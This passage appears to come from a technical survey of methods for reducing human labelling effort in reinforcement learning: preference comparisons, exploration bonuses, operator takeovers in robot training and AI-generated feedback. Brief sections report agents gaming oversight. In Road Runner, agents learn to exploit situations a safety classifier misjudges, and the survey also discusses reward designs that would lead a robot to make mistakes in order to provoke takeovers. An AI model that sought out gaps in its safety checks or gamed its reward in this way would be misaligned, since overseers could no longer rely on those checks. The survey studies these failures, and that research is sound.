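2. **Comparisons.** A program picks pairs of clips from the stored behaviour, usually those whose answers are hardest to predict, and a teacher chooses the better clip in each pair.
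3. **Reward learning.** Three reward models train on all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. **Relabelling.** The program goes through every step in the replay buffer and replaces the stored reward with the new prediction.
5. **Policy learning.** An off-policy algorithm trains the policy on the relabelled buffer, while the robot keeps acting and adding new steps.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat until the labels run out. With a budget of 1,400 labels, the two-legged robot had ten labelling sessions, one every 20,000 steps. Each session had 140 comparisons, which would take a person about nine minutes at 4 seconds each.

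### Why the stored rewards have to change

Off-policy learning reuses old steps from a buffer, and each step is stored with the reward that an earlier reward model predicted. Suppose the first model predicted a reward of 0.6 for a robot lying on its back. After the next feedback session shows that people dislike this, the updated model predicts −0.4. If 80% of the relevant steps in the buffer still have the old reward, their average reward is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the agent still learns that lying down is good. Relabelling the buffer with the updated model gives all these steps a reward of −0.4.

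Christiano and colleagues avoided this conflict by using on-policy algorithms, which need many more steps. Relabelling makes old experience safe to reuse, and it takes computing time but no human time. Each new answer then affects what the agent learns from all its past experience, including its initial exploration, before it had a task.

A fixed number of comparisons still takes a person just as long, but the agent is better by the time they run out.

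### What 1,400 labels achieved

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE by training a two-legged and a four-legged robot to walk and a cheetah-like robot to run. With 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, the agents performed as well as agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. For comparison, the researchers combined Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm. Even with 2,100 labels, the resulting agents performed worse than agents trained with that on-policy algorithm on the true reward.

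On the four-legged robot, the researchers then added the two main components, relabelling and exploration, one at a time. Relabelling alone improved performance considerably, and adding exploration made learning faster and the final policy better. Exploration also helped the on-policy method in both walking tasks, even though that method cannot reuse the exploratory steps. Showing the teacher more varied behaviour therefore seems to be useful in itself.

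Robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, needed far more labels. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in all six, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. At 4 seconds per comparison, a person would need about 3 to 56 hours to provide them.

Real people taught four behaviours by comparing one-second clips, with at most an hour of human time. A cart learned to swing a pole and a one-legged robot learned a backflip, each with 50 comparisons. A four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg and a two-legged robot learned to walk on both legs, each with 200 comparisons. A two-legged robot trained on the task's standard reward had got the maximum score while walking on only one leg.

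The researchers did the labelling themselves and knew what the algorithm needed. Christiano and colleagues, who also did their own labelling, used 900 comparisons for a backflip, 18 times as many. Both groups judged the result from videos, so the 18-fold difference is only a rough measure.

### RUNE: exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE uses its intrinsic reward only before the first comparison. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept an intrinsic reward throughout training and based it on the labels. Their method, RUNE, uses the fact that PEBBLE already has three reward models, which agree where the labels are informative and disagree elsewhere. The agent receives

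**r = r̄ + βₜ · σ, with βₜ = β₀ (1 − ρ)ᵗ**

where r̄ is the average of the three predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and βₜ is a weight that shrinks with every training step t. When a new session changes the reward models, the program relabels both parts.

Suppose the models predict 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for one action, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. Both average 0.5, but the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.33. Adding the standard deviation times the initial weight β₀ = 0.05 to each average gives 0.504 and 0.516, so the agent prefers the action the models disagree about more. Since all predictions lie between −1 and 1, this bonus cannot be much more than 0.05 per step, and it mainly affects the choice between actions that look about equally good. The weight halves every 700 to 70,000 steps, depending on ρ.

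The table shows the share of successful attempts at the end of training, with a simulated teacher. The last column shows RUNE's results with half the number of labels given in the second column.

| Task | Labels | Without RUNE | With RUNE | With RUNE, half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% | 80% |
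| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Press a button (on-policy) | 20,000 | 46% | 64% | 51% |

In all seven tasks, agents trained with RUNE on half the labels did at least as well as agents trained without it on the full number. The differences in individual tasks are less certain, because each figure is an average of only five runs. In the sweeping task, the 80% average has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

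Bonuses for unfamiliar states or prediction errors also made PEBBLE learn faster, but Liang and colleagues found that RUNE's bonus helped more and that RUNE's reward models came closer to the true reward.

### Tests with smaller budgets

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, reran both methods with 250 or 1,000 labels per task and added two changes of their own. The first is a way of choosing clips in which the robot clearly moves, and moves in different directions. The second is an exploration bonus based on a ratio:

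**g = (density of this position in the labelled clips) / (density of this position in recent experience)**

The program rescales g to lie between 0 and 1. The bonus is high for positions that appear often in the preference data but that the agent has rarely visited, so it directs exploration towards places that matter to the teacher. Like RUNE's bonus, it fades over time.

| Method | Lock a door, 250 labels | Open a window, 250 labels | Open a door, 1,000 labels | Average of six tasks |
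|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 82% | 20% | 60% | 53% |
| PEBBLE and RUNE | 54% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| PEBBLE and SENIOR | 92% | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| MRN and SENIOR | 98% | 90% | 100% | 97% |

MRN is a variant of PEBBLE that also adjusts the reward model based on how well the agent's value estimates fit the teacher's answers. In the door-locking task, MRN with SENIOR reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. RUNE beat PEBBLE by only seven percentage points on average, and it did much worse than PEBBLE in the door-locking task.

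The teacher was again a program. Ni and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real robot arm. MRN with SENIOR opened a door in 85% of 20 attempts and PEBBLE in 50%, although both had succeeded at least 95% of the time in simulation. They did no training on the real arm, so the results show how well the policies transfer but not how much human time it would take to train on a real robot.

An agent can also use simulated actions to guide its exploration. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained several models of how the environment responds to actions. Before each real action, the agent simulates many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty. The uncertainty covers the reward, the effects of the actions, and the value of the final state. Once the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy.

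Across ten tasks with a robot arm, the full method averaged 76.1% success over training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. The same planner without any of the uncertainty terms or the matching way of choosing questions reached 62.6%. Removing only the term for uncertainty about the reward, which RUNE measures as disagreement among reward models, lowered success to 75.5%. Removing the term for uncertainty about the effects of actions lowered it to 69.8%, and replacing the way of choosing questions lowered it to 69.3%. In these tasks, disagreement among reward models contributed little once the agent was also exploring for other reasons.

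### Naming skills instead of comparing clips

Comparisons help to teach one task, but a person may want a robot to learn several. Hussonnois and colleagues have a teacher watch one clip at a time and either name its category, such as running or jumping, or mark it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these answers, and the program assigns each skill to one wanted category. The skill's reward is the sum of three terms, for exploring, for differing from other skills, and for fitting its category. The third term is the logarithm of the predicted probability of the assigned category, so a skill gets −0.2 at a probability of 80% and −2.3 at 10%.

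The weight of this third part, which is based on the human judgements, starts at zero and grows as the teacher uses more of the label budget. RUNE instead reduces the weight of exploration over time. In both methods, exploration matters most at the beginning, when there are few labels.

Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are spread evenly over four wanted categories. A category label gives information about a wanted behaviour half the time. For comparisons, Hussonnois and colleagues assume the program first picks one category and asks which of two random clips shows it better. They count a question as informative if the first clip belongs to that category and the second doesn't, which happens 11% of the time. With 16 categories, the figure is 3%. Counting pairs in the reverse order too would double these figures, but they would still fall as the number of categories grows.

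In the main experiments, a simulated teacher gave 1,400 labels. With only 400, 100 or 40 labels, the skills were less useful when applied without further training, but even with 40 they were better than those from a similar method that used no feedback. At 3 seconds each, 40 labels would take two minutes.

The figure of 3 seconds per label comes from a session in which the researchers, again acting as the teachers, gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, spread over 12 rounds. They taught a point to travel to four parts of a circular room and judged still images of its path, which takes less time than judging video. Their labels differed from the simulated teacher's 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside the target area. The resulting skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels.

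### Exploration bonuses for language models

A language model can write sensible and varied answers before anyone has compared them, so it has less need of an exploration phase like PEBBLE's. But it may explore too little later, during training. If people happen to dislike its first two attempts at a humorous answer, training makes humour less likely, and the model may never write a joke they would have liked. *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper, adds that people could guide a model as it explores answers they could not write themselves.

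Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a bonus called DEPO, which is larger where past comparisons say little. The program describes the difference between two answers by a list of 512 numbers, ψ, taken from the language model's own internal activity. The bonus is

**b = c √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), with V = λI + Σ ψₛψₛᵀ**

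where the sum runs over all past comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and c and λ are settings. If all past differences pointed in the same direction and had length 1, the bonus in that direction after n comparisons would be c / √(λ + n). With λ = 1, it would start at c, fall to half after three comparisons and to a tenth after 99. This is almost the same as the visit-count reward in the previous section, except that the program counts kinds of comparison instead of visits to a state.

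During training, the program adds a bonus, b, to the estimated advantage of one answer over another. If two answers look equally good, the first has an estimated 50% chance of winning. A bonus of 1 raises that to 73%, so the model keeps writing unfamiliar kinds of answers until comparisons show that they are worse.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and three rounds of comparisons. The table compares DEPO with DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO, the method from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

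| Test after three rounds | DPO | XPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, questions like those in training | 72.5% | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Win rate, general questions | 91.2% | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Easy programming tasks solved | 57.6% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| Medium programming tasks solved | 14.5% | 15.2% | 18.8% |

The programming results come from a separate model. A reward model labeled the ordinary answers and automatic tests labeled the programs, so none of the labels came from people. The gains in win rate are small, and because all methods trained for the same number of rounds, the results don't show how many labels DEPO would save.

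### A limit on the number of questions

Theorists have studied an extreme form of this division of labour, called reward-free exploration. The agent first explores without a task until its data cover everything a policy could reach. It then receives the task and works out a policy from the stored data without acting again.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, added a person to the second phase. The program picks the stored actions about which it is most uncertain, and the person says whether each one is good or bad. The proof rests on four assumptions:

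- Every action in every situation is either good or bad, with nothing in between.
- The person's answer is right with a probability of more than ½ + Δ, where Δ is above zero.
- The person's answers follow a pattern from a known class of functions with limited complexity D. For weighted sums of features, D is roughly the number of features.
- The environment is small enough to list every state, or its behaviour follows a simple linear formula.

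Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of questions is then at most

**H · D² / Δ²**

where H is the number of steps in one attempt. The limit contains neither the complexity of the environment nor ε, the amount by which the final policy may fall short of the best one. The number of environment steps still depends on both.

An agent that asks about every step needs as many answers as steps. In standard algorithms, the number of steps grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall, so reducing ε to a tenth takes 100 times as many answers. In Kong and Yang's method, the limit on the number of answers doesn't depend on ε, because enough answers determine whether each action is good or bad, and more labels after that would not make the reward more accurate.

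The limit depends heavily on how accurate the answers are. If a person is right 60% of the time instead of 80%, Δ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the limit rises ninefold. The limit is also far too loose for planning a project. With 20 steps per attempt, ten features and a Δ of 0.3, the formula gives about 22,000 questions, not counting the unknown constant. In a small simulation, about 150 questions were enough for a nearly optimal policy, compared with about 2,000 environment steps. Choosing questions at random took about 200 answers to reach the same performance that the active method reached with 70.

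The assumption of yes-or-no rewards also matters. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses the case where humans compare whole attempts, again after exploration without a task. The number of human labels still depends on the complexity of the reward, not the environment, but it grows as 1/ε². *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) likewise finds that learning the reward takes only a small fraction of the samples needed in total.

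Kong and Yang's program can send all its questions to the person in one batch, but the theory requires exploration to have already covered the situations the agent will reach later. The experiments in which agents did badly with labels only from the beginning of training did not meet this requirement, because the agents later reached situations that the early clips did not cover. A robot with billions of possible postures cannot meet it either, so its teacher has to keep labelling as the policy changes.

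### When the combination fails

An exploration bonus can distract the agent from the task. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight of DEPO's bonus, the win rate on questions like those in training fell from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as without a bonus. A weight ten times smaller than the best one did no better. Liang and colleagues tried three rates of decay for RUNE and reported the best. Such a search takes no human time with a simulated teacher, but with real people each setting would need its own labels. Three runs that each use half the labels take 50% more human time than one run that uses all of them, so the search for a good setting could use up the entire saving.

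Exploration can also miss the behaviour that matters. In the door-locking task, Ni and colleagues plotted where the robot's hand had been and found that agents with RUNE hardly explored the area around the lock. Their reward models' predictions differed more in other places that were irrelevant to the task. When Hussonnois and colleagues picked clips at random, only 2% of the labels for a one-legged robot went to wanted behaviour. At that rate, 70 minutes of work produces 1,400 labels, of which 28 are useful. Using the category network to filter the clips beforehand raised the share above 50% for every robot.

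*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a middle course, Proximal Policy Exploration, which sends the agent to rarely visited situations close to those its current policy reaches. This keeps the labelled clips relevant, but it cannot help if the wanted behaviour is far from anything the agent has tried.

Finally, some clips are hard to judge, which can lead to wrong labels. A robot that has learned to seek unusual states may contort itself in ways that are neither good nor bad, and rules that select clips by uncertainty may pick ones in which it barely moves. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the simulated labels wrong, performance fell sharply, even with their own way of choosing clips. *PB²* (2025) accounts for hard comparisons in its tests by having the simulated teacher answer at random when two clips are nearly equal. Before asking for a label, *SPEAR* (2026)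 predicts whether the judge will be able to tell two clips apart, although its judge is an AI model that looks at images.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports one of the few tests of PEBBLE with people other than its inventors. Five volunteers gave 400 comparisons to teach a robot arm to open a window, 20 after every 10,000 steps. They saw each clip's total reward as a hint and were asked to avoid ties, although allowing ties had done no harm with simulated teachers. PEBBLE still performed poorly. A version that used the comparisons to correct a rough, hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often.

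## Human takeovers and corrections in robot training

A simulated robot can practise overnight, and people can compare video clips of its behaviour the next morning. A physical robot trains in real time and can break itself or the things it handles, so someone often has to stand by to stop it, pick up what it dropped and put the parts back for the next attempt. Once that person is there, correcting the robot takes little extra time. Methods for real robots therefore save labour mainly by shortening the training or by letting the robot train unattended.

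### What a takeover teaches

Suppose a robot arm is pressing a plug against the rim of a socket. An operator takes control, lifts the plug, lines it up and hands control back. The takeover shows that the robot's last few actions led to trouble, and the operator's movements show how to recover from a misaligned plug. Demonstrations rarely include such recoveries, because a skilled person seldom misaligns the plug.

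Recovery matters because a robot that only imitates demonstrations gets into unfamiliar situations after a small mistake, and then makes larger ones. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss. If a person also supplies the right actions for the situations the robot gets into, the loss grows only in proportion to the length. HG-DAgger, a widely used imitation method, collects these actions by letting a person take over at any time.

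### Blocking bad actions in Atari games

An early experiment on interventions used video games instead of robots. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train an agent without a single catastrophic mistake. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, the program substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and replaced the person while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

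The researchers chose a "catastrophe" for each game, and two of them watched the agents play. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders*, it was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in these two games, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

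Agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them kept causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this seemed to happen because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids an action, it gets no new examples of the penalty, and further training can erase the lesson. Even after an agent had mastered *Pong*, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, but this takes only computing time. The *Pong* Blocker also worked for other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone, so one session of human work could serve many training runs.

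### The cost of waiting for rare mistakes

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time C with a version of the identity in the first section:

**C = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed**

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophes, but the person also has to check all the harmless observations in between. The table compares the *Pong* experiment with a hypothetical agent that has already learned to avoid the forbidden zone.

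| | New agent | Agent that rarely errs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Observations per catastrophe | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed | 120 | 120 |
| Human time | 4.4 hours | 2,667 hours, or 111 days without a break |
| Labour at $31 an hour | $137 | $83,000 |
| Maximum information per hour | 240 bits | 0.8 bits |

The last row applies the information formula to error-free yes-or-no labels. When the label is almost always "safe", an hour of watching provides almost no information.

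A more competent agent can take longer to supervise because it attempts fewer catastrophes. After 200,000 frames, the *Pong* agent attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations. If the person had started watching then, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 600 times as long.

An agent that learns quickly can also save human time when dangers appear only late in a task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.1 seconds per frame, which Saunders and colleagues consider the limit of human speed, a person would need almost 2,800 hours to watch them all. They suggest having the agent look for catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulator, or letting the person take a break while the agent is in familiar situations. But a program that decides when to call the person back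 must never miss a new danger.

### A Blocker with gaps

In *Road Runner*, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the Blocker cut deaths from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 frames but could not eliminate them. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the easy first level, so training rewarded the agent for finding situations that the Blocker misjudged.

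An early version of the Blocker worked well until the agent found such a situation after 16 million frames. Deaths then rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths 20-fold.

The Blocker also acts only at the last moment, which is too late for a car already skidding towards a wall. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) added a learned model of the environment. Before each action, the program simulates several steps ahead and chooses a different action if the Blocker predicts a catastrophe in any of them. In the paper's simulated control tasks, this led to fewer catastrophes than the earlier method.

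### HIL-SERL: practice with an operator at hand

For robot arms, the usual point of comparison is now HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It has three stages:

1. **Success classifier.** In about five minutes, an operator steers the robot to collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns to tell them apart from camera images, and then supplies the task reward, which is positive only when the task is complete.
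2. **Demonstrations.** The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times.
3. **Practice with takeovers.** The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. An off-policy algorithm learns from the robot's steps and the operator's.

The program keeps demonstrations and takeovers in a separate buffer and draws half of every training batch from it, so the share of human data stays the same as the robot's own experience accumulates. If this buffer holds 2,000 steps and the general buffer holds 20,000, the program uses each step in the human buffer ten times as often as each step in the general one.

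The table shows five of the tasks. In the imitation column, HG-DAgger had the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
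| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Each of the 12 separately trained policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts, after an average of two hours of training. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 such tests, so the true failure rates may be slightly above zero. Robots trained this way took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for those trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning favours quick success because later rewards count less, whereas imitation copies the operator's pace.

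Takeovers were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never fitted the dashboard panel. But it learned to flip an object in a pan with 100% success without takeovers, which are impractical during such a fast movement.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Long takeovers that end in success can make the algorithm overestimate the value of the situations that preceded them, especially early in training. In the tasks they plotted, the share of steps under human control eventually fell to zero, but the operator had to supervise the robot until then. An average task therefore needed about two hours of the operator's attention, plus the initial recordings.

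### Using the takeover itself as the reward

HIL-SERL needs a success classifier for each task, but RLIF, an earlier method from the same university, works without a task reward. RLIF gives the action just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 50 steps earlier still has a return of about −0.6, so the robot learns to avoid the whole path that led to the takeover.

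Training a robot to avoid human takeovers, rather than to imitate them, is based on the idea that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas one trained to avoid takeovers would learn not to get that close.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who performed the tasks badly but could judge when the robot was doing badly. The table shows results with the weakest expert for each task, scaled so that the reference expert scores 100.

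| Task | Expert's own level | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers at random | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walk on two legs | About 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hop on one leg | About 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

The timing of the human interventions carried information. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a tight-fitting peg in 20 minutes, including resets, and then succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

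RLIF's weakness is that a robot gets the best possible reward for any behaviour that doesn't provoke a takeover. For example, if the operator lets the robot hover above the peg, it can't earn more reward by doing anything else.

### When people really intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. People mostly took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, whereas the simulated experts in RLIF reacted to single bad actions. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted a takeover. This should help RLIF with robots that hover without making progress, but it also means that the action just before a takeover may not be the one that caused the problem.

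People's corrections were worse than their demonstrations. The corrections also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Forcing the robot to imitate every correction may therefore limit its performance.

Q-OIL gives the robot a bonus for steps under human control, so it tries similar actions without having to copy them. With an ordinary algorithm, this bonus would lead the robot to make mistakes so that a human would take over. If each step under human control earned 0.1, a takeover of 20 steps would be worth 1.8 with γ = 0.99, more than a reward of 1 for completing the task.

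Q-OIL prevents this by estimating returns twice. One estimate, Q, includes only the task reward. The other, which trains the policy, is

**Q⁺ = r + b + γ Q(next step)**

where r is the task reward and b is the bonus, which is zero unless the person is in control. Because the formula uses Q for everything after the current step, the bonus never makes the mistake before a takeover look attractive. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10% to 50% higher than with competing methods.

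Researchers have built a simulated teacher that intervenes when progress stalls. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this teacher as with real people, a closer match than with a teacher that reacts to single bad actions. The researchers tuned the simulated teacher on data from real people, so it still needs testing on other tasks and with other operators.

### Getting more from each correction

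Two methods from 2026 keep the operator but are designed to learn more from the same amount of human work. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) filters the training data. A new policy chooses its actions fairly unpredictably, which helps it explore, and becomes more predictable as it learns. Training on some steps in the data makes the policy settle on one solution too early, while training on others hardly changes it. E2HiL estimates how much each step affects the policy's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, and leaves out the 5% of steps with the weakest effect and the 10% with the strongest in each batch.

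Across ten real-robot tasks, Deng and colleagues report 24.9% higher success and 9.3% fewer interventions. Detailed results for six of the tasks show that success rose from 66.7% to 84.2% and the share of steps under human control fell from 59.4% to 50.0%. In an hour of training, the operator would steer for 30 minutes instead of about 36, but would still have to watch for the rest of the hour.

Most of the discarded steps came from human takeovers. Many of these steps were outside the area where the robot had to work, or repeated what it had already learned. Dropping the same number of steps at random didn't produce similar gains, so the gains depended on which steps were dropped.

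*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes robot training in two ways. A separate network learns from successful human attempts to estimate how promising each situation is, and the program discourages the robot's own estimates from falling below that network's. This helps in long tasks, where the robot would otherwise be slow to learn that an early step leads to success. The program also defines a "fence" around the actions people tend to choose. The robot can pick whatever works best inside the fence, but the program pushes it back towards human actions when it goes outside.

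On five real tasks, each starting with 20 demonstrations, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice with the operator, excluding pretraining. Its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%. In the hardest task, routing two cable branches, success fell from 95% to 46.7% without the learned reference. The fence helped in four tasks, but in gear assembly success was 95% with it and 100% without it.

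In the same tests, HIL-SERL's success rates were only 0% to 16.7%, far below its original results. Luo and colleagues used its public code with the same demonstrations and update schedule, but their tasks, robot and operators were different. A method's training time in one laboratory therefore does not reliably predict how much human time it will need in another.

### Replacing the operator after one demonstration

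Even with these improvements, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out, methods such as HIL-SERL and E2HiL generally leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. AutoSERL, the method in Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, automates all three with simple rules based on a single demonstration:

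- If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the current part of the demonstrated path, the program guides it back, but never to an earlier part of the path.
- If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten automatic interventions, the program stops intervening for good.

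The table shows the minimum training time each method needed to succeed in all 50 test attempts. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Insert a plug | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
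| Open a drawer | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

AutoSERL needed 154 minutes in total, 35% less than HIL-SERL's 237. The robot could also improve on the demonstration. In one case, it inserted the plug in 54 steps, when the demonstration had taken 99.

In these experiments, a person still had to mark by hand whether each attempt had succeeded. A success classifier or a learned progress reward could do this instead, but its mistakes would affect training. The robot also started from the same position every time, except in one test with the plug. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single path offers too little guidance for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

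### Takeovers, corrected steps and hours of attention

These papers all report saving human effort, but they measure different things. In two hypothetical one-hour sessions, the operator needs 5 seconds to get oriented before each takeover.

| Measure | Many short takeovers | A few long takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Number and length | 60 of 2 seconds each | 6 of 60 seconds each |
| Share of time under human control | 3.3% | 10% |
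| Time getting oriented and steering | 7 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Time the operator has to be present | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

The first session has ten times as many takeovers as the second, but the operator controls the robot for only a third as large a share of the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) counts both the switching time and the correction itself as part of the operator's burden, and by that measure the two sessions are almost equal. Limiting the number of takeovers works well when switching takes most of the operator's time, but the number of steps the operator controls is the better measure when steering takes most of it.

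Papers also calculate the "intervention rate" differently. Suppose a person controls 100 of 200 steps in one attempt and none of 50 in the next. HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL average the rates of the attempts, which gives 25%. E2HiL divides all human steps by all steps, which gives 40%. The rate also depends on which part of training it covers, since it can be zero at the end but high on average over the whole run.

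None of these rates measures how long the person had to be present. Saunders and colleagues counted the hours of watching, which are the main burden when one person supervises one robot. Training time is a reasonable substitute if the operator stays throughout, but preparation and any pretraining that needs supervision have to be added.

### One person and several robots

Fewer takeovers save labour only if the operator can do something else in between, such as helping another robot. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how a few people should divide their attention among many robots, and proposed a measure called return on human effort. In experiments that included a simulation with 100 robots, their method of assigning people to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. They also tested it with four real robot arms and two remote operators.

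In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve real robots. One did all the steering by remote control. The other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and reset the scenes, often to situations where the robots tended to fail. Each hour of robot practice therefore took 10 minutes of human time, compared with an hour if each robot had its own operator.

Across four tasks, the robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as much work as before this training. These gains compare the robots with the starting policy, so they don't show how much labour the division of roles saved. A learned model also helped by removing idle and failed stretches from the recordings.

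The share of time a robot spends under human control limits how many robots one person can steer. If each robot needs help for a fraction f of the time, one person can steer at most 1/f robots, or two at E2HiL's average of 50%. For one person to steer twelve robots, each can need help at most 8.3% of the time, and in practice less, because several may need it at once. If each of the twelve needs help 4% of the time at random moments, two or more will need it simultaneously about 8% of the time.

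As the policy improves, the same person can handle more robots. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures automatically, so the operator doesn't have to watch every robot. Over three rounds of evaluation, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method, although ARMADA's rate started higher. If the rate fell from 40% to 16.7%, for example, the limit would rise from two robots per person to almost six.

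Robots can also share what they learn from a correction. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses takeovers on several robots to train one shared policy. The policy imitates only stretches of about a second in which the person was in control the whole time, which filters out hesitation and jerky movements around the handover. A shorter takeover still takes up the operator's time but usually gives the policy nothing to imitate.

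## Replacing human labels with AI judgements, automatic checks and self-generated rewards

Even when a program chooses its questions well, a person still has to answer them. Developers of language models often take the reward from another source, such as a second AI model, an automatic check, or the model's own confidence. A computer can then score millions of answers without anyone reading them. People still have to write the principles or checks and find out whether the answers that earn high rewards are actually good.

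### AI judges with written principles

AI feedback is a label that comes from an AI model instead of a person. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) made the approach well known. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. The program shows a judge model a request, two answers and a written principle, and asks whether answer A or answer B fits the principle better.
2. It reads off the probabilities p_A and p_B that the judge gives to the replies "A" and "B", and computes p_A / (p_A + p_B).
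3. It swaps the two answers, asks again and averages the results, because judges often favour a position.
4. A reward model trains on these averages, and the policy trains on the reward model.

If the judge gives an answer 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 0.6. This label replaces μ₁ in the loss for human comparisons.

People wrote the 16 principles Anthropic used. The company also kept human labels for helpfulness and used the AI judge only to label which answers were less harmful.

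Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost 6 cents with an AI and 67 cents with a person. The AI figure covers two passes of about 890 tokens each at GPT-4's price at the time. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier for a 2026 model, the same comparison would cost about 3 cents.

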